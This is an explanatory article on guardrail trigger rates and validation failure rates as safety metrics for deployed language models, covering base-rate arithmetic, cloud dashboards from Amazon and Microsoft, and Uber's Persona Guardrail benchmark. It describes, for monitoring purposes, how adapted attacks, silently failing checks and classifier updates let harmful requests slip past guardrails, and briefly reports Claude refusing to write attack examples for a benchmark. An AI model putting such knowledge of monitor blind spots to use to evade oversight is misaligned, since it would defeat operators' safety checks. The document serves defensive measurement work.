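# Guardrail trigger rates and validation failure rates as safety metrics for deployed AI systems

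## What the two rates count

Companies that offer a language model to the public usually surround it with guardrails, which are automatic checks separate from the main model. Guardrails inspect user inputs or model outputs and can block, alter or reroute them, or flag them for human review. Each time a guardrail fires counts as a trigger, whatever action follows. The trigger rate is the number of triggers divided by the number of items checked. Operators often also track the validation failure rate, which is the share of inputs or outputs that fail a stated rule, such as a length limit or a required data format.

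Both figures are easy to collect, because the system generates them during normal operation, and easy to treat as measures of safety. A drop in guardrail triggers can mean that the service has become safer, but it can also mean that the guardrail no longer catches harmful material, and the count looks the same in either case.

### Where guardrails sit and what they consist of

NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails software, lists five positions for guardrail checks. Input checks run before the model receives a request. Retrieval checks filter the documents that a system fetches to help the model answer. Dialogue checks steer the conversation, and execution checks inspect the model's calls to outside tools, such as a refund function, and the results. Output checks run on the finished answer. Input and output checks are the most common. *SoK* (Wang, Ji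 and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks (attempts to get a model past its safety training), adds checks that inspect the model's internal activity while it runs.

Where a check runs limits what its count can include. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers who build agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps, often with tools), warns that input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer. Material that enters partway through the chain gets no input check, so a long chain can show a low trigger rate partly because most of its hand-offs are unchecked.

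Wang and colleagues divide checkers into rules, trained models and large language models. A rule might be a fixed list of forbidden web addresses. A classifier is a smaller trained model that gives each item a score, which counts as a trigger if it is above a threshold the operator picks. A judge is a second large language model with written instructions to accept or reject. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) report in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that judges are typically five to ten times slower than classifiers, which is one reason classifiers dominate commercial products.

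A guardrail can trigger for reasons unrelated to harm. In OpenAI's example, a judge guards a customer-support agent and stops the run when a user asks for help with maths homework.

What happens after a trigger also varies. The system may refuse, delete part of the text, or use a fallback, which means sending the request to a less capable model. In shadow mode, the guardrail runs on live traffic and the system records its decisions without enforcing them. Products differ in which of these outcomes they count. BrowserStack's *Monitor guardrail decisions*, documentation from a software-testing company, defines the "Triggered" column as blocked plus redacted decisions, so it would leave out an item that a guardrail only flagged. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailDetails*, which specifies the log entry for a single guardrail decision, requires only the type of decision and the type of content checked.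 The policy version is optional, and an operator who leaves it blank will have a hard time telling, months later, whether the trigger rate changed because of the users or because of the policy.

### Broken rules and suspected harm

Validation failures entered the discussion as a reliability measure. In *The new Uptime for LLM apps*, a post for the vendor Guardrails AI, Simjee (2024) proposed guardrail failures as the closest equivalent to uptime, the share of time a service is working, for language-model services. The post argued that these services seldom crash, and that a refusal or a useless reply returns the same "success" code as a good answer, so nobody notices the problem until a customer complains. Simjee distinguished malformed output, such as a missing field or a wrong length, from off-topic output, which is much harder to detect. But the company's software also raises a "validation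 error" when a topic check fires, so a team's count of validation failures may well include both.

Validation failure rates and guardrail trigger rates have different weaknesses as measurements. A program that checks a length limit makes almost no mistakes, so the number of failures is the number of outputs that were too long. But such failures may have little to do with safety, since a perfectly formatted answer can be dangerous and a badly formatted one harmless. A harm classifier targets what the operator cares about, but its score is a guess. Its triggers therefore mix right and wrong guesses in unknown proportion, which causes most of the difficulty with trigger rates.

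A guardrail's trigger rate depends partly on the denominator. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 requests in a day, in 100,000 sessions of ten requests each, and records 5,895 triggers. The trigger rate is 0.59% of requests. If every trigger falls in a different session, the rate is 5.9% of sessions. If the triggers instead come from people who set off the guardrail with all ten of their requests, only about 590 sessions, or 0.59%, have any trigger. Counting by user can change the figure again. If a trigger rate is quoted without its unit, readers could misjudge it by a factor of ten.

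Software quirks inflate some counts more than others. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library warns developers not to add a user's message to the conversation history before it passes the check. Otherwise, a blocked message stays in the history and is sent again with every later turn. A check that scans the whole history can then trigger repeatedly on that one message, which raises the count of triggered requests but leaves the count of triggered sessions at one.

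### One equation with three unknowns

Four more terms are enough to write down what a trigger rate contains. Prevalence, *p*, is the share of all traffic that is in fact harmful or against the rules, caught or not. The detection rate, *d* (also called recall), is the share of harmful items on which the guardrail fires. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of harmless items on which it fires. A miss is a harmful item on which it does not fire. The trigger rate *t* is then

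*t* = *p*·*d* + (1 − *p*)·*f*

The first term is the harm the guardrail caught, and the second is the false alarms. Epidemiologists have used the same identity for decades to relate the share of positive tests to the share of sick people, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* sets it out in its preliminaries. The operator observes only *t*, which is not enough to determine the three unknown quantities on the right.

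If 1,000 of the same 1,000,000 requests are harmful, the guardrail, with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, fires on 900 harmful requests and 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Together these make up the 5,895 triggers, a trigger rate of 0.59%. Precision, the share of triggers caused by harmful requests, is 900 out of 5,895, or 15%. The guardrail misses the other 100 harmful requests.

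If the attackers change the form of their requests and the detection rate drops to 30%, with nothing else changing, the guardrail fires on 300 harmful requests and still on 4,995 harmless ones. The trigger rate falls slightly, from 0.59% to 0.53%, while misses rise from 100 to 700.

An attentive operator could well notice the drop of 600 triggers, because if requests are independent of each other, chance alone would move a count of this size by only about 77 from day to day. But a drop in triggers looks like good news, and reading through them would not show whether it is. Reviewers would find 300 harmful items where they used to find 900, which is exactly what they would find if two thirds of the attackers had left. Reviewing triggers reveals the product *p*·*d*, but not which of the two factors changed.

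There is a standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by solving the identity for prevalence:

*p* = (*t* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

On the original traffic, the formula gives the correct prevalence. The trigger rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by 0.0895 percentage points, and dividing that by 89.5 points gives 0.1%. After the attackers have changed the form of their requests, an operator who still assumes a detection rate of 90% divides 0.0295 by 89.5 and gets 0.033%, or about 330 harmful requests. This suggests that harmful traffic has fallen by two thirds, but its volume is unchanged and seven times as much of it is getting through. With the new detection rate of 30%, the formula gives 0.1% again, so the error comes from the outdated detection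 rate rather than the algebra.

According to Edwards and colleagues, the error rates must carry over from the sample that produced them to the population under study. *From case counts to probability sampling* (2026), a simulation study of pandemic surveillance, calls the estimator unbiased in large samples "under constant test characteristics". This assumption is stronger for a guardrail than for a blood test, because people whose requests are blocked have a reason to try something else.

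The correction is unreliable when harm is rare, even if its inputs are reported honestly. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because the validation study included only 32 uninfected people. The guardrail example is also sensitive to this rate. If the actual false-alarm rate were 0.4% but the operator assumed 0.5%, the trigger rate would be 0.49% and the formula would give a negative number of attacks.

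Operators get the detection rates *d* and *f* from red-teaming (authorised attempts to defeat the safeguards to find weaknesses) or from an adjudicated sample (a set of real interactions for which independent reviewers have settled the correct labels). The trigger rate cannot replace either source. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a paper on a production framework for agents, treats allow and block rates as pointers to cases worth investigating, not as estimates of error.

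### Axelsson's argument about rare events

The trigger rate in the example barely changed when the guardrail lost two thirds of its power, because 85% of the triggers were already false alarms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) analyzes the same problem in software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. It starts with a medical example, in which a test is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. People who ignore the disease's base rate guess much higher, and Axelsson admits to having been surprised too.

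The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), makes the same case for a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions. Each intrusion touches about ten records, so Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events, two of them hostile. Suppose the detector catches every intrusion. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 events, it produces one false alarm a day, and about two thirds of alarms are real. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, it produces a hundred false alarms a day, and about 2% of alarms are real. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% matters much less, reducing the share of real alarms from 66% to 58% at the stricter false-alarm rate, so the false-alarm rate is what limits the system's usefulness. The unit matters here too, since an error rate of 1 in 100,000 per record would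 produce ten false alarms a day instead of one.

Axelsson was concerned about how false alarms affect the person who answers them. Studies of control rooms in power stations and mills suggested that operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false, and Axelsson expected a lone security officer to learn to ignore the system.

The opposite error, a missed detection, is a minor concern in the paper. When no alarm sounds, the chance that nothing is wrong stays close to 100% whatever the detection rate, because problems are so rare. That is true, but the percentage can mislead when applied to a guardrail. Where one missed request can do serious damage, the number that matters is how many harmful requests get through. In the worked example, that number rises from 100 to 700 after the attackers adapt, while the share of untriggered requests that are harmless falls only from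 99.99% to 99.93%.

Recent tests of AI guardrails show the same pattern. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, evaluated detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. Their best detector scored above 0.98 on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall on which 1 is perfect. Its precision was 0.893 when one item in ten was an injection, but 0.070 when one in a thousand was, a rate Shire and Kim consider realistic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of an agent's runs were under attack, and a precision of 0.4% when one run in a thousand was. The same detector fired on 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but on 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. So even *f* varies with the mix of innocent people using the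 service.

### Why a rate falls

A lower trigger rate therefore has at least five possible causes, and each can produce the drop in the worked example. The figures below are per 1,000,000 requests, and every row after the starting point gives about 5,300 triggers.

| What changed | Harmful requests | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (5,895 triggers) | 1,000 | 90% | 0.5% | 100 |
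| Fewer attacks | 330 | 90% | 0.5% | 33 |
| Attacks in a new form | 1,000 | 30% | 0.5% | 700 |
| A looser threshold | 1,000 | 85% | 0.445% | 150 |
| Different users, whose harmless requests look less suspicious | 1,000 | 90% | 0.44% | 100 |
| A check that fails to run on a tenth of requests | 1,000 | 81% | 0.45% | 190 |

The misses range from 33 to 700 behind one and the same reading.

An ordinary model release can apparently change a guardrail's trigger rate substantially, even when users do nothing new. In a second paper, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied probes, small classifiers that work on the main model's internal activity. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the main model without changing the probe. Across 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and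 fell to half or less in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. In all 18, the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost exactly as well as before, so a routine test of ranking quality would have missed the change.

Of these causes, broken checks are perhaps the easiest to overlook. In OpenAI's Guardrails library, a check that cannot run, for instance because of a misspelt model name, returns "not triggered" by default, and the request goes ahead. Developers must switch on a stricter mode to get an error instead. Under the default, a crashed guardrail and one that finds nothing to catch both add zero to the count. BrowserStack's panel avoids this confusion by separately reporting the share of checks that did not run as "Skipped", with a breakdown of the reasons.

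### What the rates are good for

The rates are useful for several purposes, mostly ones that require *d* and *f* to stay constant for only a few hours or days. Simjee advised establishing a baseline for each application, raising an alarm when failures grow faster than requests, and auditing individual failures from time to time. This catches a faulty release or a badly worded new instruction to the model within minutes, without requiring an estimate of true prevalence.

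Attack campaigns show up in the same way if the guardrail recognises the form they use. If 5,000 extra harmful requests arrive in a day and the detection rate is still 90%, triggers rise from 5,895 to 10,395 and the trigger rate rises from 0.59% to 1.03%. Counting triggers by user as well as by request then helps distinguish a few determined accounts from a technique spreading through a forum.

The number of reviewers needed depends on how many triggers there are and hardly at all on what caused them. At two minutes each, 5,895 triggers take about 196 hours to read, which would occupy about 25 people for an eight-hour shift. 85% of the triggers they read will come from harmless requests. An operator who cannot provide that many reviewers has to raise the threshold or review a sample, and the trigger rate is the right figure for choosing between them.

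A trigger rate is also reasonably good for finding over-blocking. When harm is rare, the second term of the identity dominates, so the trigger rate depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on the number of attacks. The detector with an F1 above 0.98 in PIDS-Bench still flagged roughly a third of a set of harmless, security-related prompts from public collections. Breaking the trigger rate down by topic or customer would expose such a problem quickly, and reviewers can confirm it because every false alarm is in the trigger log. Misses are not in that log, so an operator who wants to count them has to sample the traffic that passed. In the worked example, the original 100 misses are among 994,105 requests that did not trigger the guardrail, or about one in 9,900.

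## Cloud dashboards: what Amazon and Microsoft report to operators

Many companies rent their guardrails from the cloud provider that hosts their model. The provider runs the checks on its own servers and supplies a dashboard that shows how often they trigger. A small company may have no other regular measurement of its guardrails. Amazon and Microsoft both offer such dashboards, but they count somewhat different things.

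### The counters

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out language models through a service called Bedrock. Applications can send text to a Bedrock guardrail through the ApplyGuardrail operation, and the resulting counts go to CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics* defines the two counters needed to calculate a trigger rate: "Invocations", the number of requests to ApplyGuardrail, and "InvocationsIntervened", the number of those requests in which the guardrail intervened. Other metrics cover response time, the amount of text checked, client and server errors, and throttled requests, which AWS turns away because too many have arrived.

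Operators can split most of these figures by input and output and by guardrail version. AWS also lets them split interventions and text volume by policy: harmful content, forbidden topics, forbidden words, sensitive information, and grounding (whether an answer keeps to its source documents). It doesn't split invocations by policy, so operators calculating a rate for a single policy have to use the whole guardrail's invocation count as the denominator.

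Bedrock also has a counter closer to a validation failure rate. Its automated reasoning checks compare an answer with rules the operator has expressed in logical form, and "FindingCounts" counts the findings of each type. A finding can be that the answer is valid, and one request can produce several findings, so the total is not a count of failures.

Microsoft announced similar charts for its Azure OpenAI service in March 2024. It argued that without monitoring, developers could hardly know how a content filter behaved on live traffic. The charts show the number and rate of blocked requests, the block rate over time for each category of harm, and the spread of severity levels within each category. Another chart shows how many requests matched a blocklist, a list of forbidden terms. Operators reach the full report through Azure Monitor, Microsoft's equivalent of CloudWatch.

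Azure Monitor also provides separate metrics that operators can chart themselves. In November 2024, Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI monitoring data reference* listed "Total Volume Sent for Safety Check", "Harmful Volume Detected", "Blocked Volume", "Safety System Event" and "Potential Abusive User Count". Bedrock's guardrail metrics include no equivalent of the last one. A Bedrock operator who wants to count triggers per user or per session has to keep a separate log.

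### One request, several counters

Suppose a customer-support assistant on Bedrock calls ApplyGuardrail on each user message and then on the model's answer. If both pass, the exchange adds two invocations and no interventions. If the guardrail blocks the message, there is no answer to check, so the exchange adds one invocation and one intervention.

A Bedrock guardrail can mask personal details, for example by replacing a phone number with a placeholder, and let the rest of the text through. It can also run in a detect-only setting, a form of shadow mode. AWS mentions neither in its definition of the intervention counter. In the ordinary sense of "intervened", masking would count and detection alone would not. An operator can check by sending 20 messages with invented phone numbers through a separate test guardrail and seeing whether the counter rises.

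If detection alone does not count toward the reported rate, switching a policy from blocking to detect-only will lower that rate at once, even though the users and the classifier are the same and more harmful text gets through.

Azure apparently separates detection from blocking. Microsoft blocks a prompt or a model's answer when its content exceeds the severity threshold for a category, and the application receives an error naming that category. A rise in blocks can therefore also appear in the application's error charts, where an engineer may mistake it for a technical fault.

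The table shows which counters each outcome should increase. The Azure column is inferred from the metric names, and "probably" marks cases that AWS's definition does not settle.

| Outcome of one check | Bedrock | Azure OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing found | Invocations | Total Volume Sent for Safety Check |
| Blocked | Invocations, InvocationsIntervened | Total Volume, Harmful Volume Detected, Blocked Volume |
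| Personal details masked | Invocations, probably InvocationsIntervened | No obvious counter |
| Detected, no action taken | Invocations, probably nothing else | Total Volume, Harmful Volume Detected |
| Error during the check | Invocations, and either InvocationClientErrors or InvocationServerErrors | No obvious counter among the safety metrics |
| Throttled | InvocationThrottles only | No obvious counter among the safety metrics |

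Server errors lower the Bedrock trigger rate, but throttling doesn't. If a tenth of checks end in server errors, those checks stay in the denominator and a trigger rate of 0.59% falls to 0.53%. If AWS throttles a tenth of requests instead, they are excluded from both the numerator and the denominator, and the rate stays at 0.59%.

### From counters to an alarm

For checks on user input, the trigger rate in Bedrock is

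trigger rate = InvocationsIntervened (input) / Invocations (input)

CloudWatch can do this division automatically and plot the result. The operator has to use the guardrail's "Invocations" metric, which is in the "AWS/Bedrock/Guardrails" namespace. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-runtime inference using CloudWatch metrics* lists a metric of the same name that counts calls to the model, which is in the "AWS/Bedrock" namespace. If some model calls skip the guardrail, dividing by the model's count makes the trigger rate look too low.

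Published advice on alarms deals mostly with capacity. AWS's *How to Create a CloudWatch Dashboard to Monitor Amazon Bedrock Inference Workloads* covers usage, latency, throttling, quotas and cost, and a Microsoft walkthrough sets up quota-based alerts, so operators have to work out a sensible threshold for trigger-rate alarms themselves.

The service from the earlier worked example receives 1,000,000 requests a day and records 5,895 triggers. If traffic is even through the day, that is about 41,667 requests and 246 triggers an hour. Chance alone would move the hourly count by about 16 in either direction. One reasonable rule is to raise an alarm when the input trigger rate exceeds 0.75% in at least two of the last three hours. That rate is about 313 triggers an hour, which exceeds the average by more than four times the usual chance variation. Real traffic is less even, so an operator should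 check the rule against a few weeks of past data before relying on it.

The attack campaign from the earlier example, with 5,000 extra harmful requests in a day, raises the rate to 1.03%, and the alarm goes off after two hours. If the same 5,000 requests take a form that the guardrail catches only 10% of the time, the rate reaches 0.64%, the alarm almost certainly does not go off, and 4,500 of the extra requests get through.

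Using the wrong denominator can stop the rule from working even for the attack that the guardrail recognises. If the operator divides by all invocations, both input and output, the normal rate is 0.30% and the attack raises it to only 0.52%.

Small services have the opposite problem, which is frequent false alarms. With 200 requests in an hour, the expected number of triggers is 1.2. Two triggers make the rate 1%, so about a third of ordinary hours would exceed the 0.75% limit. Requiring a minimum number of requests, or measuring over a longer period, avoids most of these false alarms.

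An operator could add an alarm for unusually low trigger rates. The earlier fall in the detection rate from 90% to 30% reduces triggers by only 25 an hour, which is hard to tell from chance, but an alarm set to go off when the daily trigger rate drops below 0.56% would catch it. The operator would still have to find the cause, which could be as harmless as a colleague switching one policy to detect-only for a test.

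### What the counters leave out

Operators who follow the companies' own advice could easily mistake a count of triggers for a count of attackers. Microsoft recommends using the block rate to understand trends in harmful requests, and an AWS support article suggests that if attempts to retrieve sensitive information keep increasing, a user might be trying to obtain unauthorised data. Both readings depend on the guardrail's error rates staying the same. The AWS article also advises operators to check whether the guardrail works correctly when the metrics rise, and to look into unwanted behaviour that it failed to detect, but operators cannot do either using the counters.

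A dashboard would show the same 5,895 triggers whether 900 or 100 of them were correct. Azure's severity chart adds detail but doesn't show how many triggers were correct, because severity is also the classifier's estimate. If the classifier misclassifies a harmful request as harmless, the chart shows it as harmless too.

The dashboard does not show which of the requests that passed should have been caught. AWS's more detailed record of a single check, described in *GuardrailInvocationMetrics*, also does not show whether the decision was right. Its fields for coverage, processing time and usage can help an engineer find out, for example, why one check was slow.

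Operators also get little information about the classifier itself. Bedrock lets them filter by guardrail version, and because each numbered version is a saved copy of their settings, this helps them separate the effects of their own changes. But no filter identifies the version of the trained classifier that applies those settings. If AWS retrains the classifier, the chart can change while the guardrail version number stays the same.

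### When the provider changes the classifier

The best-documented case of such a shift comes from Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text for toxicity, roughly meaning rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) used the service in February 2023 to rescore a public collection of about 100,000 text openings, whose original scores dated from before September 2020. It counted a text as toxic if it scored above 0.5.

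The number of toxic texts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports a 49% reduction, but these counts give 46%. If an operator had used Perspective as a guardrail with that threshold, the trigger rate on the same text would have dropped from 22.0% to 11.8%. A higher threshold would have made the drop steeper. About 25,000 of the full sentences from which the openings came originally scored 0.75 or higher, but only 5,228 did in 2023.

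The changes affected recent data too. Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the output of 37 language models on HELM, a public benchmark that had been running for only about six months. Thirteen models got a different share of toxic answers, which changed 24 places in the ranking. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd with the same output. Jigsaw had a mailing list for updates but warned that it could not announce every one and that scores might change without notice.

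Jigsaw retrained the classifier partly to remove known errors, and an early version had rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. Some of the 10,000 or so texts that lost their toxic label may have been false alarms, and others correctly labelled the first time. An operator watching the trigger rate would have seen it nearly halve, but couldn't have told from that whether the newer scores were better.

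*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a newer review of 241 papers that used or studied the service, points to the same weakness. It criticises Jigsaw for retraining the model without a changelog or an option to stay on a fixed version, which made results from different times incomparable. It also reports that the service scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from the published documentation. An operator who did not know this would have counted a long message as checked when most of it was not.

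Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day. After that nobody will be able to rescore old texts, so Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million snippets to preserve some record of how the classifier behaved.

This evidence shows that a hosted classifier can change enough to halve a trigger rate, but it doesn't measure how often Amazon or Microsoft change theirs, or by how much. Operators can test for such changes. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a control set of texts and rescore it regularly, and the same method works for a guardrail. An operator could send the same 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages every night to a separate copy of the guardrail, which keeps the test out of the live counts. If 900 of the harmful messages normally trigger it and one night only 700 do, while the operator's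 settings are unchanged, the provider has most likely changed something. The test does not show how the guardrail handles kinds of harm that are missing from the set.

### What official monitoring rules ask for

Neither the European Union's main rule on monitoring deployed AI nor current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires trigger rates. The European rule, Article 72 of the AI Act, covers providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. As amended in July 2026, it requires providers to write a monitoring plan and to systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can judge whether it still meets the Act's requirements (marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). The article names no metric. A provider could include trigger rates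 in its performance data, but reporting them alone would hardly show that a system still complies.

A binding template for the monitoring plan was supposed to provide more detail. The European Union dropped it in the 2026 amendment because it considered a harmonised template not strictly necessary and thought providers needed flexibility. The European Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027.

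The start date is not entirely clear. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the main duties for high-risk systems now begin on December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. Because Article 72 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert treats it as in force since August 2, 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. On that reading, some providers must already monitor compliance with requirements that do not yet apply to them.

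*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a March report from the US agency NIST, lists problems for others to solve and sets no requirements. It draws on three workshops and 87 papers. Workshop participants complained that there were no standards to monitor against, and one said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". The report also cites a warning that the lack of standard metrics can lead to misleading measures of performance. Another recurring complaint was about access to information, because developers, hosting companies and the businesses that use their models each see only part of the system. With a rented guardrail, the operator knows what its users are trying to do, while the provider knows when the classifier changed.

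## Uber's guardrail for customer-facing agents

In October 2026, Uber engineers published *Persona Guardrail*, which describes the guardrail Uber runs around its customer-facing agents, such as a ride-booking assistant. The paper gives error rates for several versions of the guardrail, so readers can calculate the trigger rate each version would produce and compare it with how much that version catches.

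### Permitted and forbidden purposes

Uber's guardrail is based on what each agent is for, whereas many guardrails screen for kinds of harm, such as violent content or attempts to override a model's instructions. Each agent has an allowlist of purposes it may serve and a blocklist of purposes it must refuse, both written in ordinary language. For a travel agent, the allowlist might include changing the user's own hotel booking, and the blocklist might include changing someone else's.

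For a new agent, Uber uses a language model to draft an allowlist from the agent's code and product requirements. The guardrail then runs in shadow mode on live traffic, and Uber adds legitimate requests that the draft missed. The blocklist starts from known attack techniques and common types of off-topic requests. The team that owns the agent decides whether to refuse off-topic requests.

The guardrail checks both the user's request and the agent's reply. It first sends the request and the agent's lists to Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model that Uber runs on its own servers. The model outputs a single token, "allow" or "block". If the request is allowed, the agent does its work, and the same model then checks the final reply against separate lists for replies. The user has to wait for both checks, so Uber wants 90% of them to finish within 100 milliseconds.

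That time limit affects how many attacks get through. On test sets for one production agent, the model Uber chose approved 99% to 100% of legitimate requests but also 15% of attacks. A related model, Qwen3-VL-30B, approved only 7% of attacks and 96% to 99% of legitimate requests, but its median response time was 150 milliseconds, compared with 95 for the chosen model.

If someone asks a banking agent for a poem and the guardrail blocks the request, Uber counts that as a correct decision. The detection rate is therefore the share of out-of-bounds messages that the guardrail blocks. Even if the guardrail made no mistakes, some of the requests counted in its trigger rate would be harmless.

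### What Uber records

For every check, Uber logs the decision, the agent, whether the check was on a request or a reply, the policy version, the time taken and the final outcome. Its monitoring shows allow and block rates for each agent. Routine metrics contain no message text, but Uber keeps a limited sample of messages for debugging and refinement. It removes or reduces sensitive content in the sample and deletes the sample after a set period.

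Uber adjusts the guardrail mainly by rewording the lists. When a policy goes live, the system stores a fixed copy of its lists, and any later edit goes into a new candidate, so the logged version identifies the exact lists behind each decision. It also helps to split the trigger rate by agent. In Uber's benchmark tests, the best allowlist wrongly blocked 6.4% of legitimate banking messages but 0.8% of legitimate travel messages, so a company-wide trigger rate could rise just because more customers used the banking agent.

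Uber's engineers do not infer errors from allow and block rates, which are "not themselves estimates of false-positive or false-negative rates". They are equally cautious when a policy in shadow mode disagrees with the active one, because the active policy may be wrong.

### Four versions on the same messages

To measure errors, Uber built a benchmark called PAGE (Persona-Aware Guardrail Evaluation). It contains 2,180 labelled requests and replies for four imaginary agents, which handle office email and calendars, Slack messages, banking, and travel. Of these messages, 1,004 are legitimate, 500 are attacks, 496 are out of domain, and 180 mix a permitted request with a forbidden one. Many of the out-of-domain messages are hard to recognise because they would be valid for one of the other agents, such as a hotel booking sent to the banking agent.

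Uber adapted some messages from existing benchmarks and had Claude Opus 4.8 write many of the others. Claude refused to write attacks, so the engineers generated most of those from templates.

They then compared several versions of the guardrail, all using the same model. The generic judge receives only a general description of the agent. For the refined allowlist, the engineers reworded the first draft after studying its mistakes. The figures below leave out the 180 mixed messages.

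| Version | Detection rate | False-block rate | Attacks caught | Out-of-domain messages caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic judge | 75.0% | 3.7% | 92.6% | 57.3% |
| Refined allowlist | 95.3% | 3.6% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| Blocklist alone | 51.0% | 8.7% | 87.2% | 14.5% |
| Both lists | 98.0% | 8.2% | 99.2% | 96.8% |

All four versions catch most open attacks. They differ mainly on polite, competent requests meant for some other service. A blocklist is a list of things to refuse, and nobody can list every subject that a banking agent shouldn't discuss. Adding the blocklist to the allowlist catches a few more messages but more than doubles the false blocks.

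The benchmark probably favors the allowlist somewhat. Uber based the labels on the same allowlist that it gave the guardrail, so the blocklist version loses accuracy whenever the two lists classify a message differently. The refined allowlist had a further advantage because the engineers had studied errors on these same messages before rewording it. To check for this effect, they split the benchmark in half. The first draft scored 92.4% accuracy on one half, and a draft revised using that half scored 96.0% on the other. The improvement therefore carries over to messages they had not used. But about one in six messages in the main collection duplicates another, so the two halves may be more alike than two samples of real traffic would be.

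The false-block rate depends heavily on how mixed messages are labeled. These messages contain one permitted and one forbidden request, and the refined allowlist blocked 92.2% of them. The false-block rate is 17.1% if they count as legitimate and 3.6% if they count as violations. The trigger rate is the same either way because the guardrail's decisions don't change.

### What the trigger rates would look like

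Suppose an agent receives 100,000 requests and 5% of them fall outside its purpose. Uber does not publish the real share. Suppose also that the benchmark's error rates, which pool requests and replies, apply to these requests. The four versions would then produce the following results.

| Version | Trigger rate, by request | Correct blocks | False blocks | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic judge | 7.3% | 3,750 | 3,515 | 1,250 |
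| Refined allowlist | 8.2% | 4,765 | 3,420 | 235 |
| Blocklist alone | 10.8% | 2,550 | 8,265 | 2,450 |
| Both lists | 12.7% | 4,900 | 7,790 | 100 |

The blocklist fires on 2,630 more requests than the refined allowlist, yet it misses about ten times as many out-of-bounds requests. Its precision is 24%, against 58% for the refined allowlist. A manager who read a high trigger rate as strong protection would therefore prefer the blocklist to the refined allowlist. Choosing the lowest trigger rate doesn't work either, because it selects the generic judge, which misses five times as many out-of-bounds requests as the refined allowlist.

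The trigger rate can also barely change when a guardrail improves. The first draft of the allowlist had a detection rate of 90.1% and a false-block rate of 3.7%, which gives a trigger rate of 8.0%. Refining the allowlist raises the trigger rate by less than 0.2 percentage points but cuts misses from 495 to 235.

On the benchmark itself, though, the refined allowlist fired more often than the blocklist. It fired on 49% of the 2,000 messages, compared with 30% for the blocklist, because half the messages were out of bounds and the allowlist caught nearly all of those. When violations are rare, false blocks account for most of the blocklist's triggers. The allowlist fires less often than the blocklist until about 10% of requests are out of bounds, where the two rates are equal.

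Detection rates also depend on the mix of violations. The blocklist's 51.0% rate is an average over roughly equal numbers of attacks and out-of-domain messages. If 90% of the out-of-bounds requests on a real service were off-topic rather than attacks, the blocklist would catch only about 22% of all out-of-bounds requests, while the refined allowlist would still catch about 94%. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026), which tested a different guardrail on deliberately difficult cases, warns against reading such results as rates for live traffic and calls for a separate sample of ordinary requests.

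### Requests that are too long

Uber also reports a validation failure rate. The guardrail accepts prompts of up to 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the system rejects longer ones before the model runs. In a sample of 23,738 production prompts, 2.1% (about 500) were over the limit, and 85.7% were under 1,000 tokens.

The limit protects speed, since a few very long prompts could delay all the others. The 2.1% doesn't measure intent, because the check fails a customer who pastes in a long chain of emails as well as an attacker who sends a long message, and it passes a short attack.

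The failure rate can also change for reasons unrelated to users. Uber could reduce it by raising the limit. If the count includes the instructions and lists that accompany each message, longer lists would put more prompts over the limit even if customers' messages stayed the same.

Counting these rejections in the trigger rate would be misleading. In the example above, if 2.1% of requests failed the length check and the refined allowlist fired on 8.2% of the rest, the combined rate would be 10.1%, close to the blocklist's 10.8%. Uber avoids this by tracking length rejections with operational measurements such as delays and server load.

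### Shadow mode and the search for errors

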